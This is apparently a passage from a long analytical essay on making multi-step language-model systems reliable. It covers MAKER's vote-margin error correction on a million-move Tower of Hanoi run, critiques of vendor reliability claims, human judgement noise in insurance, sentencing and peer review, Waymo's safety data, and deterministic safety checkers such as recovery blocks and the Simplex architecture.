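For each move, the system keeps calling the model until one answer has k more votes than any other. To find how often this picks the right answer, suppose that each vote goes to the right answer with probability p and otherwise to a single wrong one. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Swapping every vote produces a mirror-image sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original contains k more right votes than wrong ones and the mirror image k fewer, so the original is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as probable. This ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences,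 and one of the two answers eventually wins. The right answer therefore wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The rule comes from the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. An inspector using this test updates the odds between two hypotheses after each observation and stops once the odds strongly favour one, so the sample size is not fixed in advance. Here, each vote multiplies the odds in favour of the answer it supports by p/(1 − p), so a lead of k votes always gives the same odds, however many votes it took to reach. Among tests with the same error rates, Wald's needs the fewest observations on average.

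If each vote has a 90% chance of being correct, a majority of five errs about 0.9% of the time. Voting until one answer leads by three errs about 0.14% of the time and takes fewer votes, 3.7 on average, because most cases end after three votes in a row for the same answer.

If the task has s steps and p is the same at each, the system completes all of them with probability

1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]ˢ

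To reach a target probability t on a long task, k must be at least about

ln(s / ln(1/t)) / ln(p/(1 − p))

and the system rounds this up to a whole number. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At p = 0.99, raising k by one makes it possible to do 99 times as many steps at the same overall reliability. The total number of calls grows in proportion to s ln s, only slightly faster than the task itself.

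For the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives these probabilities of a perfect run:

| Lead required (k) | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote turns a probable failure into a near-certain success. Without voting, a model that is right on 99.9% of moves would make its first mistake after about 1,000 moves on average.

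The short steps are essential because voting works only if correct answers match each other, and a call that makes m moves must get all of them right to produce a matching answer. In the cost formula of Meyerson and colleagues, making m moves per call multiplies the expected cost by about 1/pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the probability of getting each move right. At p = 0.99, the factor is 2.7 for 100 moves per call and about 23,000 for 1,000.

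MAKER also avoids the explosive growth of von Neumann's first design. Von Neumann had to keep several copies of every signal because each of his majority elements could fail. In MAKER, an ordinary program counts the votes and stores one copy of the winning position, which it passes to the next call. One copy is enough only if the program is very reliable. If it recorded a wrong position an average of once every million steps, the chance of a perfect run would fall to about 35%, however accurate the models' votes were.

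### The million-step run

The team measured how often various models made a wrong move, then chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not do extended reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer mistakes and would have needed fewer votes, but it would still have cost more to run. The openly available gpt-oss-20b would have cost less than gpt-4.1-mini, but the team found its hosting service less reliable than OpenAI's.

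Responses of ordinary length from gpt-4.1-mini were wrong about once in 1,000. The error rate hardly changed with the number of disks, as hoped, since each call sees only one position. But responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. In preliminary tests, confused reasoning often became repetitive, and badly formatted answers often came from confused reasoning. The team therefore discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and asked again, a method they call red-flagging.

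With k = 3, MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle without error, using more than three million calls. It would also have succeeded under a simpler rule that accepts the first answer to get three votes. After the first three rounds, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as the theory predicts.

Move 10,241 took 18 rounds, far more than any other. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In some responses, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top one and moved disk 13 onto that peg, where disk 2 was actually on top. The team's published sample responses include two versions of this mistake, which make the same illegal move but put disk 13 at different ends of the list. MAKER compares the new position as well as the move, so it counted the two versions as different answers, which split the wrong votes. The correct answer eventually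 won, and extra samples drawn afterwards showed that its lead kept growing.

The evidence on repeated errors is mixed. Before the main run, the team ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 random moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. But if its error rate was about one in 1,000, each run contained only about ten wrong moves. If each error had a 20% chance of recurring, there would still be about an 11% chance that the two runs shared none. The test could have detected heavy repetition, but not the moderate amount that matters over a million moves.

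The main run provided a much larger sample. If all moves were equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two moves. Both were wrong far more often when the team accepted overlong responses as votes and repaired badly formatted ones. Red-flagging reduced these double errors, which the team regards as its main benefit, since it barely changed the average error rate. So errors recurred on the same moves even in this very uniform task, but red-flagging and a three-vote lead together were enough to overcome them.

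A few hard steps can make a perfect run much less likely while barely changing the average error rate. Suppose the model is right 99.9% of the time on nearly every move but only 90% of the time on 1,000 of them. Its average error rate rises from 0.10% to about 0.11%, but with k = 3 the chance of a perfect run falls from 99.9% to about 25%. A larger k would solve that problem, but it would not help on a move where the model prefers one wrong answer. If the model is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, the vote is right 23% of the time with k = 3 and 16% with k = 4. Testing a random sample of moves would probably miss one such move in a million.

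### What the run depended on

The result shows that a long chain of stochastic steps does not have to fail. The chain formula remains correct, but redundancy can make the error rate of each step low enough for a chain of a million steps to succeed. How far this applies to other tasks depends on several features of the puzzle.

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy in order to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. A few lines of ordinary code can apply these two rules without error, so an engineer who wanted only the solution would not use a language model. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the puzzle is a test bed. That is a fair reply for error correction, but the run did not test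 any step that needed a language model's judgement.

They also supplied the decomposition. The puzzle is already divided into moves, and a short list of disks contains everything the next call needs. An agent that handles an insurance claim or changes a large program may need to remember a remark from much earlier, and someone has to decide what each call sees. If that decision leaves out a relevant fact, every voter lacks it. According to the paper, the method's main limit is that it is unclear which important tasks can be divided this way.

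Every move had one right answer in a fixed format, so a program could compare votes by checking whether they were identical. Two good summaries of a report would almost never match word for word. A system could use a model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, as the authors suggest, but the combining step would then introduce errors, and von Neumann's floor would apply. Because the answers were known, the team could also measure p and choose k before the main run. When nobody knows the answers, that calibration would require a trusted way to judge outputs.

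The filter was a deterministic check on the format and part of the content. It required a move made of three whole numbers and a position in which each of the 20 disks appears exactly once, so it caught answers that lost or duplicated a disk. A slightly stronger check, for legal moves, would have rejected both wrong answers at move 10,241 without any vote. The million-step run is therefore more direct evidence for redundancy combined with fixed checks than for redundancy alone.

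Meyerson and colleagues also see a safety benefit in very small steps, because a model given only one narrow step is easier to confine and audit, and using several separate agents on each step would make collusion harder. The puzzle contained no incentive to misbehave, so the run provides no evidence about this benefit.

### Beyond the puzzle

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the million-step run. The team's own extension is a preliminary experiment on multiplication. Some model calls propose ways to split a problem in two and combine the results, others vote on the proposals, and others solve the smallest parts and vote on the answers. With enough votes, this system solved every five-digit by five-digit problem in its test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. Unlike MAKER, it worked out how to split the problems itself. But each problem still has one right answer,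 which an ordinary calculator can find.

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) make a much larger claim for business tasks. They work for Lyzr, which sells software for building agents. Their system divides a job into small actions, gives each action to several models from different companies, groups the answers by meaning and uses the answer from the largest group. If the vote is close, it collects more answers. The title refers to a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities.

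They say that five agents that each err 5% of the time have a combined error rate of 0.11%, and that 13 agents meet the manufacturing standard of 3.4 errors in a million. They also say that tests in three business settings showed a 14,700-fold improvement in reliability at 80% lower cost. The 0.11% is, apart from rounding, the result of applying the formula for a majority vote of independent agents to an assumed error rate of 5%. The 14,700-fold improvement is that assumed rate divided by the standard. A company would need about 880,000 consecutive actions without a mistake, each checked against a known right answer, to show directly, with 95% confidence, that errors are as rare as the standard requires.

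They explicitly assume independence and justify it by the use of different random seeds and temperatures. They also cite earlier work on self-consistency, a method that samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common final answer. By their account, it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points. Such a gain shows that many of the errors were random, but not that hardly any were systematic, which a defect rate of a few in a million requires. A new seed gives another draw from the same probabilities, so it cannot help when the instructions are ambiguous or when most of the probability is on a wrong answer.

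Using models from several companies gives a stronger reason to expect independent errors, but the errors may still be correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that a panel of nine model judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

Even very rare shared errors would make the system miss the target. If all the models give the same wrong answer on one action in 1,000, the system makes at least 1,000 errors per million actions, about 300 times the standard, no matter how many agents vote. The software that groups answers by meaning has the same limit, because a grouping mistake can change the result even when most of the models are right. Patel and colleagues analyse correlated errors, but their headline figures are best read as a vendor's claim about what would happen if errors were nearly independent.

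*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) offers a theory for systems that do more than vote on one answer. It divides a task into many true-or-false claims, such as "this step of the proof is valid". Some agents judge single claims. Others check whether a small group of claims is consistent, as a software test checks whether several pieces of code work together. The agents exchange results over several rounds, and a claim that one agent left open may follow from the other claims.

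For example, suppose a check covers three steps of a proof and passes only if all three are valid. If it passes, all three are confirmed at once. If it fails and other agents have already confirmed the first two, the third must contain the mistake. If it fails and two of the steps are still unconfirmed, the check cannot show which one is wrong.

The mathematics comes from low-density parity-check codes, which protect digital messages by adding many small, overlapping checks. A technique called density evolution tracks the share of unresolved items from round to round. In the simplest case, each claim belongs to three checks, each check covers six claims, and every check can settle one unknown claim once it knows the other five. Let a be the share of claims on which the agents abstain at the start, and x the share of messages to the checks that are still unresolved. One check settles a given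 claim with probability (1 − x)⁵. A message stays unresolved if the agent abstained and neither of the claim's two other checks settles it, so after the next round the share is

x′ = a[1 − (1 − x)⁵]²

If a is below about 43%, repeated rounds bring x to zero in a very large network. If a is 45%, the process stalls with about a third of the claims unresolved. As with von Neumann's majority element, a small change in the quality of the parts determines whether the network recovers. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik extend the method to checks like the one in the proof example, to checks that return no verdict, and to messages lost between agents. They show that these failures have different effects, so a designer may gain more by improving one than another.

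Small networks can also get stuck on particular claims. If two open claims always appear together in the same checks, more rounds may never separate them, but an extra check that covers only one of them can. The theory shows where another check would help, which is more specific guidance than simply adding agents.

Its main assumption is that parts fail only by giving no answer, so any verdict that arrives is correct by the standard the system uses. Redundancy is far more effective against missing answers than against wrong ones. If three components each abstain 10% of the time, independently, and are otherwise always right, the system lacks an answer only 0.1% of the time. If they instead gave wrong answers 10% of the time, a majority vote would be wrong 2.8% of the time. Red-flagging in MAKER uses the same difference by turning some wrong answers into missing ones, which the system can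 request again.

Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik state that their theory does not cover confident wrong answers or correlated failures, the two kinds of error that cause most of the trouble with language models. The theory fits best where something other than the language models guarantees the verdicts. One of their examples, Hilbert, combines language models with Lean, a deterministic program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Hilbert proves 99.2% of the problems in miniF2F, a collection of formal mathematics problems.

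## The view that human judgement is the right standard

In the arguments about compounding and redundancy, the goal is a run without errors. Some people think an AI system need only match human judgement on the same cases. People now do most of the work that companies want to give to AI systems. Courts, hospitals and insurers depend on people even though they disagree with each other, change their answers from one day to the next and make mistakes.

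The lawyer who writes the blog benrinker applies the argument to the legal profession and warns lawyers to be careful about calling a language model a "stochastic parrot". Critics use the term because a model recombines language from its training text, but lawyers also learn from what other lawyers wrote, borrow the language of judges and look for the words most likely to persuade.

To apply this standard, someone has to know how often people are wrong, and few organisations have measured it.

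### Bias, noise and the noise audit

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argued for such measurement in their 2021 book *Noise*. They use "noise" to mean the variance of a set of judgements, as distinct from its bias. Suppose the right premium for a policy is $10,000 and three underwriters quote $8,000, $10,000 and $15,000. The average quote is $11,000, so the bias is $1,000. Noise accounts for about 90% of the mean squared error.

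In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman describes "system noise" as unwanted variability among people who ought to be interchangeable, such as judges sentencing the same defendant. The book divides it into three parts:

system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Level noise occurs because some judges are harsher than others on average. Stable pattern noise comes from lasting differences in how judges respond to particular cases, such as when one judge is hard on fraud and another on drug offences. Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgement of the same case at different times.

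Running one model twice measures something like occasion noise, while differences between people are more like differences between models. An insurer that replaces 50 underwriters with a single model removes the differences between underwriters, but the model's own tendencies then become a bias that affects every customer. Prices could become much more consistent but less accurate.

Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues point out in *Noise* (Harvard Business Review, 2016) that organisations often assign professionals to cases arbitrarily and expect them to treat identical cases alike. To test this expectation with a noise audit, an organisation writes a few realistic cases, has many of its professionals judge them separately, and compares the answers. Because the audit doesn't require knowing the right answers, it can be used in fields where they never become known, but it can't measure bias.

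The best-known audit took place at a large insurance company. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem Noise* dates it to 2015 and reports that it included 48 underwriters. Kahneman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), describes the measure as the difference between the premiums set by two randomly chosen underwriters, divided by the average of those premiums. Executives expected a difference of about 10%. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median was 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out.

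Quotes of $7,250 and $12,750 differ by 55% of their average. Kahneman concluded that the underwriters were "absolutely wasting their time" assessing risk. If the company averaged four independent quotes for every policy, the typical gap between two such averages would be about half as large, but still well above what the executives expected.

### Judges and scientific reviewers

In 1974, the federal judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, tested themselves. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) describes how 50 district judges received the same written reports on convicted defendants, five a week for six weeks, and stated the sentence they would impose in each case. Twenty of the reports came from real cases typical of the circuit's work.

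In 16 of those 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all. In the first case, the median sentence was ten years and a $50,000 fine, but sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. The disagreement was widespread, with twelve judges giving at least 15 years and another twelve giving eight years or less.

Nearly all the judges were relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others, so adjusting for each judge's average severity would remove little of the disagreement. Experience on the federal bench did not appear to reduce it either.

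Parole narrowed the differences between sentences: in the first case, the time before the defendant could first be released ranged from one year to six years and eight months. In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) put 16 hypothetical written cases to 264 federal judges. They acknowledge that some disagreement might disappear if judges had more than the seven facts supplied for each case. But TRAC's *Examining Current Federal Sentencing Practices*, an analysis of more than 370,000 actual federal cases completed between 2007 and 2011, finds that judges in the same courthouse can give very different typical sentences for similar cases.

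Neither experiment measured whether a judge would give the same case the same sentence a month later. The most famous evidence that a judge's decisions vary over time is disputed. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported in 2011 that, across 1,112 rulings, eight Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a meal break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without lawyers, who succeed less often, tended to come last before a break. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

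Glöckner showed in 2016 that scheduling could also produce part of the drop. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will make fewer of them at the end of a session, whether or not the judge is hungry. The original study therefore can't establish how much a judge's decisions vary with time since a meal.

Better-controlled evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which twice sent about a tenth of its submitted papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment and analyse it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 experiment, in which the reviewers did not know that a paper had been duplicated.

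| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random choice | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about half | 50.6% |

Two committees that each accepted papers at random at the 2021 rate of 22.7% would disagree on 35.1% of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The real committees disagreed only about a third less often than that. They agreed least about which papers were the very best. One committee in each pair chose 29 papers in total for prominent presentation and the other chose 25, with only three in common. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the same kind of noise at another conference, ICLR, and its simulation with three reviewers per paper reproduces the 2021 disagreement rate.

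Cortes and Lawrence also split the variance in the 2014 reviewers' scores into two parts: 1.28 for the quality that reviewers agreed on and 1.27 for each reviewer's personal opinion of a paper. Averaging three independent opinions would cut the personal variance to a third, so two committees' average scores should correlate at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75. The observed correlation was 0.55, close to the correlation expected between two individual reviewers. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, so their three opinions were less independent than the calculation assumes.

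Even if the committees had agreed, they could have been wrong. Among papers accepted in 2014, scores had no significant correlation with later citations, although among rejected papers they did. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the process was good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but few other professions have compared so many of their judgements with later outcomes.

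### How often people make routine mistakes

Sentencing and reviewing are hard to score, but routine work is easier, and engineers who assess nuclear plants have estimated its error rates for decades. In human reliability analysis, a human error probability is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission contains the standard tables for the THERP method. HEART, which J. C. Williams introduced in 1986, is a quicker method that uses broad types of task.

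| Task | Method | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading a digital display | THERP | 0.1% |
| Skipping an item in a long written procedure with boxes to tick | THERP | 0.3% |
| The same without boxes to tick | THERP | 1% |
| Routine, well-practised, rapid task that needs little skill | HEART | 2% |
| Fairly simple task done fast or with little attention | HEART | 9% |
| Complex task that needs much understanding and skill | HEART | 16% |

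Analysts then adjust these values for working conditions. In HEART, a shortage of time can multiply the error probability by up to 11. If an analyst thinks that half of this effect applies, the multiplier is 1 + 0.5 × (11 − 1) = 6, which raises the error probability for a routine task from 2% to 12%.

These estimates of human error are less exact than they look. Records of real errors were scarce, so Swain and Guttmann relied heavily on their own judgement and on data from other kinds of work. They gave uncertainty ranges, so an estimate of 0.3% could mean anything from 0.1% to 0.9%. Williams drew his values from published experiments. In a benchmark exercise in the 1980s, teams analysing the same task produced error probabilities that differed by more than a factor of ten.

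The chain formula applies to people as well. Someone who skips 0.3% of the items in a procedure completes all 20 steps about 94% of the time, and someone who makes an error on 2% of steps completes all 20 correctly about 67% of the time. Noticing and repairing mistakes would raise both figures. These rates describe trained staff doing familiar tasks, mostly with a written procedure. An insurer can't use them to judge whether an agent that fails a third of its office tasks is worse than a clerk, because a whole task includes many steps and an unfamiliar case may need judgement. For that comparison, clerks would have to do the same tasks as the agent.

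### People and models on the same cases

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, made that kind of comparison by giving GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by other researchers. The experiment varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent did not. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had in the earlier study. Changing its instructions did not make it behave more like the judges.

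Posner described a further experiment in an April 2026 lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without a mistake. The experimenters counted any departure from the law as an error but accepted that some departures may be legitimate, since certain legal standards leave room for discretion.

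Whether these results favour the models depends on what judges are for. According to a Washington Post column quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the judges' response to sympathy may be a human failing or a form of wisdom. Posner leans towards wisdom, and asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges. If he is right, some of the variation counted as unwanted in a noise audit is a response to facts that matter, and a model trained to remove it would make judging worse.

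The models' consistency may also depend on asking them in the same way each time. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested models on how ordinary English speakers would apply a legal text to a set of facts. Changing only the format of the question could lead a model to a very different conclusion, and the models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, conclude that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. A fair test of consistency would give both people and models reworded versions of the case, because disputes never reach courts in a standard form.

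Some evidence from teaching favours the models. In a Stanford study described in University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026), 16 US law professors prepared 40 questions on contract law and rated short answers without knowing who had written them. They rated the AI's answers above those of other professors. But these ratings are opinions, and a fluent answer can please an expert who would find a mistake in it on closer reading. ABA Journal (2026) reports that AI can mark law exams with close to human accuracy. However, when the only available standard is another professor's marks, this comparison measures agreement with a grader who may also be inconsistent.

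The most striking recent result on accuracy comes from medicine. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., Microsoft, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into an interactive test. The person or model starts with a short description, chooses questions and tests, and gives a diagnosis. Experienced general physicians got about 20% of their cases right. Microsoft's system, in which one language model plays a panel of doctors with different jobs, got 80% right, or 85.5% when configured for the highest accuracy.

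That result is also evidence that combining a stochastic model's outputs can work, but the human score is a poor standard. The 21 physicians worked without colleagues, search engines or reference books, and the journal publishes cases because they are unusual. A hospital would send many of these patients to a specialist. Human consistency in medicine is also a poor guide to the truth. In one older study cited in Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book, two psychiatrists who separately diagnosed 426 hospital patients agreed on the illness only half the time.

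### Waymo and the average driver

Driving allows human drivers and AI systems to be compared over far more cases, with the consequences recorded for both. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
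|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers over the same distance. The count includes crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault. The comparison covers the whole system of sensors, software and vehicle, so nobody has to work out how errors in the separate parts combine.

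The human baseline comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard to meet, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo also has no suitable public data for taxi drivers, and it can't adjust for the time of day.

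Police never hear about many crashes involving human drivers, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers, assuming that 32% of these crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the figure for serious injuries. The reduction in injury crashes also varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

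Waymo produced the comparison itself, using methods its researchers published in peer-reviewed journals. The crash counts come from reports that federal regulators require, and the company publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. This is much stronger evidence than a vendor's unsupported claim, though Waymo still chose the baseline. Waymo describes the result as the effect of its cars on current road safety and does not claim that beating the average driver makes them safe enough. Deaths are rarer, so comparing them alone takes many more miles.

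Few other uses of AI have records like these. Wrong insurance quotes and badly reasoned judgments may never be discovered, and then nobody knows the human error rate the system is supposed to match.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Even if a model and a person make the same number of mistakes, the mistakes may not do the same harm. Suppose 1,000 offices each receive the same unusual kind of claim, and each clerk has an independent 1% chance of mishandling it. About ten offices get it wrong. Now suppose all the offices use one model, which has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes it mishandle every such claim. Usually no office gets it wrong, but one time in 100, all of them do. The expected number of errors is ten in both cases.

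When human judges make different errors, the people they judge also get a second chance. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, one committee would have accepted 14.9% of the papers the other rejected. A business refused a loan at one bank can try another, but if both banks use the same model, it will probably get the same answer. Cortes and Lawrence argue that when errors are inevitable, variation may prevent a group from always suffering the same one. Varied answers also expose some errors, because two offices that disagree have a reason to look again.

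Supporters of the human standard reply that people share errors too, because they go to the same schools, follow the same manuals and hold the same prejudices. And once someone finds a model's mistake, its maker can correct every copy. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars after some had illegally passed stopped school buses. No employer could retrain 3,000 drivers as quickly as Waymo updated the software, but Austin's school district reported further violations after the update. A car that passes a bus without hitting anyone also leaves the injury figures unchanged, so a good average can hide a repeated fault. The supporters' reply is convincing only where someone looks for such faults and tests the correction.

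People may also be better at knowing when to ask for help. A clerk who has an odd claim with an incomplete file can call a colleague, whereas a model may give a confident answer from the same file. In the Second Circuit study, some judges declined to give a sentence and said they needed more information.

The evidence for human self-knowledge is mixed, however. Chairs at NeurIPS 2021 could mark a decision as borderline. Counting disagreements explained by those marks as agreement lowers the disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%, so the marks don't account for about two-thirds of the disagreements. On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. Authors also overestimated their chances, with the median author expecting about a 70% chance of acceptance when about a quarter of papers were accepted. The insurance executives also underestimated their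 own company's noise by a factor of five.

A model can also stop to ask a question when its designers have given it a way to. To compare people and models fairly, a researcher would give both the same cases, including some with missing facts, and count how many of each one's errors came with a warning. A system with a higher error rate could be safer to use if it flagged most of its errors and someone dealt with them.

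The objection about responsibility would remain even if the model won every such test. People affected by a decision can ask a judge for reasons, appeal to a higher court and criticise the judge by name. Posner thinks this matters most in close cases, which he would leave to a person "so we can argue about it". He adds that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer, but accepts that judges' published reasons also often differ from their real ones, which makes this difference between people and models smaller.

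One reply is that a company can answer for its product, as Waymo does when it issues a recall. Courts can order it to pay damages, and regulators can take its cars off the road. That works for physical harm with a clear cause, but a prisoner who thinks a sentence is unjust wants a decision from someone with the authority to change it. Being responsible for a decision also doesn't make it accurate. The judges in the 1974 study were fully responsible for their ordinary sentences and still disagreed enormously.

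Courts also surround each judge with rules of evidence, lawyers and appeals, so society relies on the whole system rather than one person's unaided judgement. A model that outperforms a lone judge on a written case has not yet matched a court. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines an arrangement that keeps the court in place but has a language model help to write the judgment. The human judge still controls the reasoning and is responsible for the decision. That responsibility reduces errors only to the extent that the judge examines the draft before signing it.

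## The view that deterministic checks must set the limits

Some engineers would let a language model propose any action, as long as a deterministic program decides which proposals take effect. In an agent that handles refunds, for example, the model reads a customer's message and proposes an amount. An ordinary program then pays it only if the order exists, the amount is no more than the customer paid, and the company hasn't already refunded the order. As long as the program and its records are correct, the company never refunds more than a customer paid, even if the model misreads every message.

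This guarantee covers only what the system won't do. The customer may still get the wrong amount, and a program that rejected every proposal would meet the guarantee but be useless. An evaluation of such a design should therefore measure both how often it lets through something it should have stopped and how much work it completes.

### From recovery blocks to safe fallbacks

The idea is much older than language models. Randell (1978), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, wanted programs to tolerate mistakes in their own design as well as occasional hardware malfunctions. Running three copies of a faulty program doesn't help, because all three produce the same error. His solution was the recovery block, in which the program saves its state, runs its main version, and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the program restores the saved state, runs a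 second, differently written version, and applies the test again. If no version passes, it reports an error.

Suppose there are two versions, each wrong with probability e. The test accepts a share a of wrong results and rejects a share r of right ones, and all these events are independent. The test then rejects any one result with probability

R = e(1 − a) + (1 − e)r

The block gives a wrong result with probability ea(1 + R) and no result with probability R². With e at 10%, a at 5% and r at 2%, it is wrong on 0.56% of cases and gives no result on 1.3%. A majority vote of three versions would be wrong on 2.8%.

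The test also helps when the versions fail together. If both are wrong on exactly the same tenth of cases, and the test still checks each result independently, the block is wrong on about 1% of cases and gives no result on about 9%. A vote among versions with the same mistakes would still be wrong on 10%.

These benefits require someone to write a good test. Avižienis points out that a vote can use one general procedure for any program, whereas an acceptance test has to suit the particular service. Johnson notes in *Software Design Techniques* that restoring a saved state doesn't undo what a failed version has already done to the equipment it controls. Similarly, an agent can't unsend an email, so the check has to come before the action.

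Sha's Simplex architecture has a complicated controller that performs well, a simple one that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. In many control systems nobody can tell whether a command is correct, but Sha argues in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that it is enough to know whether the system could still recover after carrying it out. Crenshaw (2008) says the combined system keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the complicated one.

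For example, a car might be moving at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 45 metres ahead. The simple controller only brakes, slowing the car by 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the braking rate, or 40 metres here. The complicated controller issues a command every half-second, and its next command would keep the speed unchanged. The decision module calculates that the car would then be 35 metres from the obstacle but need 40 metres to stop. It rejects the command and hands control to the simple controller, which stops the car with 5 metres to spare. If the obstacle had been 60 metres away, the module would have allowed the command without checking whether it was the best one.

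The module checks the state after the command, not the present one, because the handover has to happen while the fallback can still work. Sha adds that faults in the complicated part must not be able to corrupt the simple parts, and that the simple parts must run in time. The safety engineer Philip Koopman applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars under the name doer/checker. He warns designers never to let the doer, the part that plans, override the checker. If it can, a fault in the doer can again cause a crash, and engineers have to verify the doer as thoroughly as the checker. He also accepts that a checker simple enough to verify will forbid some safe actions, and may, for example, keep a car out of a narrow alley it could have driven through.

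Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software was new and complex, but its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal software, the aircraft is supposed to stay within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle.

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a presentation of Sha's 2001 paper, Foo concludes that dividing a development budget among several different versions can either increase or reduce a system's reliability, and that it matters most to have one simple, dependable part that can perform the critical functions. This counts against relying on redundancy alone.

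Some systems have no simple controller that anyone can verify. In the original Simplex, engineers must trust both the simple controller and the decision module. Mehmood (2021) describes a variant in which they need to trust only the module. The fallback controller supplies a sequence of commands that should bring the system to safety after the proposed command. If the module calculates that the sequence works, it allows the command and stores the sequence. Otherwise, it follows the last sequence that passed, so the system always has a way to reach safety that it has already checked.

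This works because checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. MIT CSAIL also uses this difference in a design for self-driving cars. An office agent's fallback is often to change nothing and pass the case to a person, which is safe for a refund but not for a car on a motorway.

### What the common checks guarantee

Format checks guarantee the least. Serving software can force a model to follow a format by giving zero probability to every next token that would break it. The next program can then always read the output, which removes one common failure. But a model that has to return an email address can still return the wrong person's. A strict format can also cause mistakes. If a form requires a date of birth and the document doesn't contain one, the model has to invent a date unless the form also allows "unknown".

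Type checks go further by examining a program's text before it runs. They can reject any program that tries to add a customer's name to a price, whatever the name and the price are. But a program that adds the wrong two prices has no type error.

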